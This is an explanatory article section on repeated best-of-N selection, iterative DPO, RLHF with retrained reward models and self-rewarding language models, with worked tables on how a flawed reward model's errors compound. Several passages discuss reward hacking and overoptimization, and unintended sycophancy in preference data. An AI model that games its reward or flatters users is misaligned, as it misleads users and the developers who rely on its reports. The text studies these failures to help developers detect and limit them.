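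These success rates overstate how useful the method would be to a developer who didn't know what to look for. One correct guess out of five counted as a success, so the developer would still have to test the other four. Hu and colleagues also tested only datasets they had built to contain a trait. In the Olmo 3 pairs, where the sycophancy arose unintentionally, Blank and colleagues found that selecting the 25,000 pairs most associated with it raised the rate by less than 3 points compared with a random subset. The signal was spread too widely to isolate a small group of suspicious pairs.

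Reading examples can catch empty praise, and counting features across the dataset can catch a length bias too small to notice in any one pair. For traits that aren't visible in the text, developers need to train a model on the data and test its behaviour, with random pairs and swapped labels as controls. A small trial may miss the problem. Blank and colleagues needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to reproduce the full increase in sycophancy.

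## What happens when selection and training are repeated?

A developer who has trained a model on selected responses can sample from the new model, select again and train again. If every round copies the best-of-N distribution perfectly, the batch sizes multiply, as they do with BOND's updated anchor. Two rounds at N = 4 give the best of 16 draws from the original model, and a third gives the best of 64. Each round raises the probability of scoring at or below any given level to the power N, so k rounds give the best of N^k original draws.

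Three rounds at N = 4 therefore match one round at N = 64 with 12 responses per prompt instead of 64, but the developer has to train the model three times.

The selector's errors compound by the same formula. The table compares a perfectly accurate reward model with the earlier one, which gives its top score to the 1% of responses that have a serious flaw. Quality is in standard deviations above the original average.

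| Rounds at N = 4 | Equivalent batch | Quality, accurate reward model | Responses with the flaw | Quality, flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.77 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 3 | 64 | 2.34 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 4 | 256 | 2.83 | 92% | −1.63 |

With an accurate reward model, each round improves quality less than the one before, because selection narrows the range of scores. With the flawed reward model, quality peaks after two rounds and then drops sharply. A developer who inspected the model after one round would find the flaw in only 1 in 25 responses.

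### Why real rounds don't multiply exactly

Models rarely learn to match the selected responses perfectly. In the RAFT experiments, the final models scored well below best-of-N selection from the initial model. Early stopping or a KL penalty can also limit how much the model improves in each round. If each round achieves only the equivalent of best-of-2 selection, three rounds are equivalent to best-of-8.

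DPO can instead target a stronger policy than the selection used to build its data. With β at 0.1, pairing best-of-4 responses with fresh draws targets a best-of-31 policy. If the developer resets the reference to the newest policy each round, the target after three rounds is best-of-31³, or almost best-of-30,000. Training normally stops well short of that.

Limited data removes some variety by chance. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calculates that replacing the data with a sample of n examples removes an average of 1/n of the current diversity. With 10,000 examples from one distribution, ten rounds would remove about 0.1% of the diversity. Selection has a much larger effect, since one round at N = 4 halves the variance of scores.

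The formula also assumes that the reward model ranks later responses as accurately as the original ones. But each round moves the policy's responses further from those the reward model was trained on.

Sessa and colleagues tested compounding on summaries. Reward levelled off when models were trained to copy a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 distribution, soonest for best-of-4. It kept rising when models repeatedly learned to copy the best of two or four responses from an updated policy, with essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. These results fit the formula, but they measure reward, so they don't show whether true quality improved as much.

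### Keeping the same reward model

Iterative DPO often keeps the same reward model while the policy changes. In each round, the developer samples responses from the current policy, ranks them, pairs the best with the worst and trains on the pairs. *AIPO* (2024) describes an early example, Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, which used UltraFeedback prompts and ranked the responses with PairRM.

New responses are important to the method. When Kim and colleagues reused the same pairs and updated only the reference policy, the model did worse than when they also improved the responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that iterative DPO consistently beat DPO on a fixed dataset. It also found that a separate preference model classified newly generated samples more accurately than DPO's implicit reward.

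*SelfCite* (2025), which trains models to cite the parts of a text that support their answers, ran three rounds of SimPO with about 2,000 new best-of-N examples in each. The model improved most in the first round and less in the next two. The model trained with PRS also kept improving for three rounds.

Repeated selection and training can also amplify small biases. With the earlier reward model that slightly favours long responses, three perfect rounds at N = 4 would raise the share of long responses from half to two-thirds. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) counters this with a length penalty. Its 7-billion-parameter model reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% without writing substantially longer responses.

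*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) examines continued reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier, a system that checks answers but sometimes makes mistakes. In some runs, true reward rose more slowly than with a perfect verifier but reached a similar level. In others, it levelled off at a lower level or eventually fell.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that a small number of rounds, usually fewer than ten, is much less likely to cause reward hacking than fully online training. But limiting the number of rounds is a weak safeguard by itself. If training perfectly reproduced the effect of selection each time, ten rounds of choosing the best of four responses (N = 4) would be equivalent to choosing the best of about a million responses from the original model.

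### Retraining the reward model

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected human comparisons of its latest models' responses in weekly batches and retrained the reward models as the data arrived. Meta warns that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on responses from the latest model.

Meta trained five successive versions this way. From the third onwards, Meta's own reward models scored Llama 2 above ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 2's lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Meta also checked for overoptimization with a reward model trained on varied public data and found no sign of it.

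The third version, which Meta trained only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds, Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions. Meta says this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran a controlled version of the loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers and also measured true quality. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons and used PPO to train a 410-million-parameter policy against it.

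In the first round, quality fell below zero on the large model's scale once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the SFT model. In the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained. Selection alone would move the policies much less, since four perfect rounds at N = 4 end only about 4.5 nats from the start. Retraining may therefore matter less when selection is gentle.

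Starting each round from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round recovered poorly from early overoptimization, and their average quality stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

### Models that judge their own responses

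In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model they were training judge its own responses. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and graded each response three times on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the grades and trained the model with DPO on the best and worst responses to each prompt.

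The paper's three iterations include an initial round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the seed data, so the model learned from its own judgements in only two rounds. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 and are not adjusted for length.

| Stage | Win rate | Pairs ranked as people ranked them | Top-graded responses that people ranked first | Relative response length | GSM8K |
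|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on seed data | 9.9% | 78.7% | 41.5% | 1.0 | 60.3% |
| First DPO round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 44.3% | 1.4 | 59.3% |
| Second DPO round | 20.4% | 81.7% | 43.2% | 2.3 | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge without new human data. The seed grading examples had contributed far more, raising its accuracy on pairs from 65.1% to 78.7%. The model got better at recognising the best responses, which matters most for choosing winners, in the first round but not in the second. Some of the gain in win rate may come from longer responses. The model didn't improve on mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues expect the improvement to level off eventually.

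*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the model to judge, by having it evaluate its own judgements. This raised the model's agreement with GPT-4 by up to 12.34% compared with ordinary self-rewarding at the same stage.

Repeated rounds also make the best and worst responses harder to tell apart. If scores start out normally distributed and the model learns to match the best of four responses exactly, the average gap between the best and worst of four falls from 2.1 standard deviations to about 1.4 after one round and about 1.1 after two. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) widens the gap by taking rejected responses from a past model and using a future model to improve the chosen ones. The past model contributed more of the gain. *DRIFT* (2025) instead uses real responses that left users dissatisfied as the rejected ones.

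Self-judging can also reinforce a model's preference for its own style. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges it tested favoured responses from their own model family more than people and unrelated judges did. Better reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), two reasoning models rated their own responses too highly, though one only slightly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a "self-confirming loop", in which rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce its confident mistakes.

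*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies an extreme case in which the reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own response. When the KL penalty has weight β = 1, the policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is proportional to π², where π is the current model's distribution. Each round therefore squares the odds between any two responses. If a model starts by giving one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds, whether or not it is correct.

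### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved where such a loop ends. In their theory, a curator sees K samples and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the curator's reward. The next model copies the distribution of these picks exactly. Each round then satisfies

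new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((K − 1)/K) × variance of e^r / e^(r_max)

The average reward rises with each round as long as some responses have higher rewards than others. As the rounds continue, it approaches the maximum, r_max, and the variance in rewards approaches zero. The proof requires that rewards cannot exceed r_max and that the initial model has some chance of producing responses with rewards arbitrarily close to it. If the initial model can produce responses with a reward of exactly r_max, those responses keep their original relative proportions, and the probability of all other responses approaches zero.

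The theorem concerns the curator's reward, not true quality. In the example with the 1% flaw, the flawed responses score highest, so a model in this loop would end up writing only flawed responses.

Mixing in data from a fixed source, such as real text or samples from the initial model, limits how much the model changes. The average of e^r still rises above its starting level. If the curated share of the data is below 1/K, the model's KL divergence from the fixed source stays within a limit, no matter how many rounds follow. With K = 4 and a curated share of 20%, that limit is 1.39 nats.

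Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the effect with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They used a classifier's confidence as the reward. Although the reward wasn't tied to a particular class, some classes became much more common than others over repeated rounds. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, and the reward still rose before levelling off.

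The selector's accuracy sets another limit. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a verifier that accepts or rejects samples. Filtering reduces random errors but pulls the model towards the verifier's mistakes. In their linear regression model, repeated training converges to the verifier's estimate, and stricter filtering changes only how fast it converges. A model that starts out less accurate than the verifier can therefore improve until it is equally accurate, while one that starts out more accurate eventually gets worse.

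They also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it on its own filtered samples. After 40 rounds, its images looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 digits in the dataset. Without filtering, the images got much worse.

People's preferences may also change during the loop. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users gradually come to prefer what the model produces. Without outside data, a response with a large enough initial advantage takes over, and users' preferences shift to match it. With enough outside data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point.

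### Less variety to select from

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reports an experiment with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Qwen3-8B's chance of solving a problem in one attempt rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Best-of-N training may cause a larger or smaller loss, but any such loss leaves the next round with fewer problems that have a correct response to select.

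High token entropy can hide a lack of variety in a model's solutions. The self-distilled model had higher token entropy than one trained with GRPO, but it solved problems in fewer distinct ways.

Developers can recover some variety by raising the temperature. After RLHF, Llama 2 achieved its highest best-of-N rewards at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, and Meta recommends adjusting the temperature as training progresses. But a higher temperature won't reliably recover a solution that the model has almost stopped producing.

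A model's other abilities can decline while its score on the target task rises. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) consistently found this pattern in simple self-improvement pipelines. In models trained with basic reinforcement learning to write code, coding performance also rose and then collapsed.

### Fresh labels, old data or a new reward model?

Wolf and colleagues compared several ways to update the reward model. Training it on only the newest 1,000 comparisons was enough to prevent the collapse seen in the first round. Keeping all earlier comparisons worked best, but by the fourth round this meant four times as much data. Mixing old and new comparisons without increasing the total worked only slightly better than using new comparisons alone, so most of the benefit of keeping old comparisons seems to come from having more data.

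When each reward model had 70 million parameters, combining the models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as keeping all the comparisons.

Fresh human labels can also stop a flaw from compounding. If the next reward model learns from them to penalise the flaw, the next round makes the flaw less common. A reward model that trains on its own labels, as in repeated West-of-N, can adapt to new responses but gets no outside evidence that the flaw is a mistake.

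Keeping old responses in the policy's training data can preserve skills such as rhyming, but it doesn't correct the reward model, and any flawed winners from earlier rounds stay in the data. Real data limits both useful and harmful changes, and a small amount may not prevent the harmful ones. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image generator from deliberately misleading selections.
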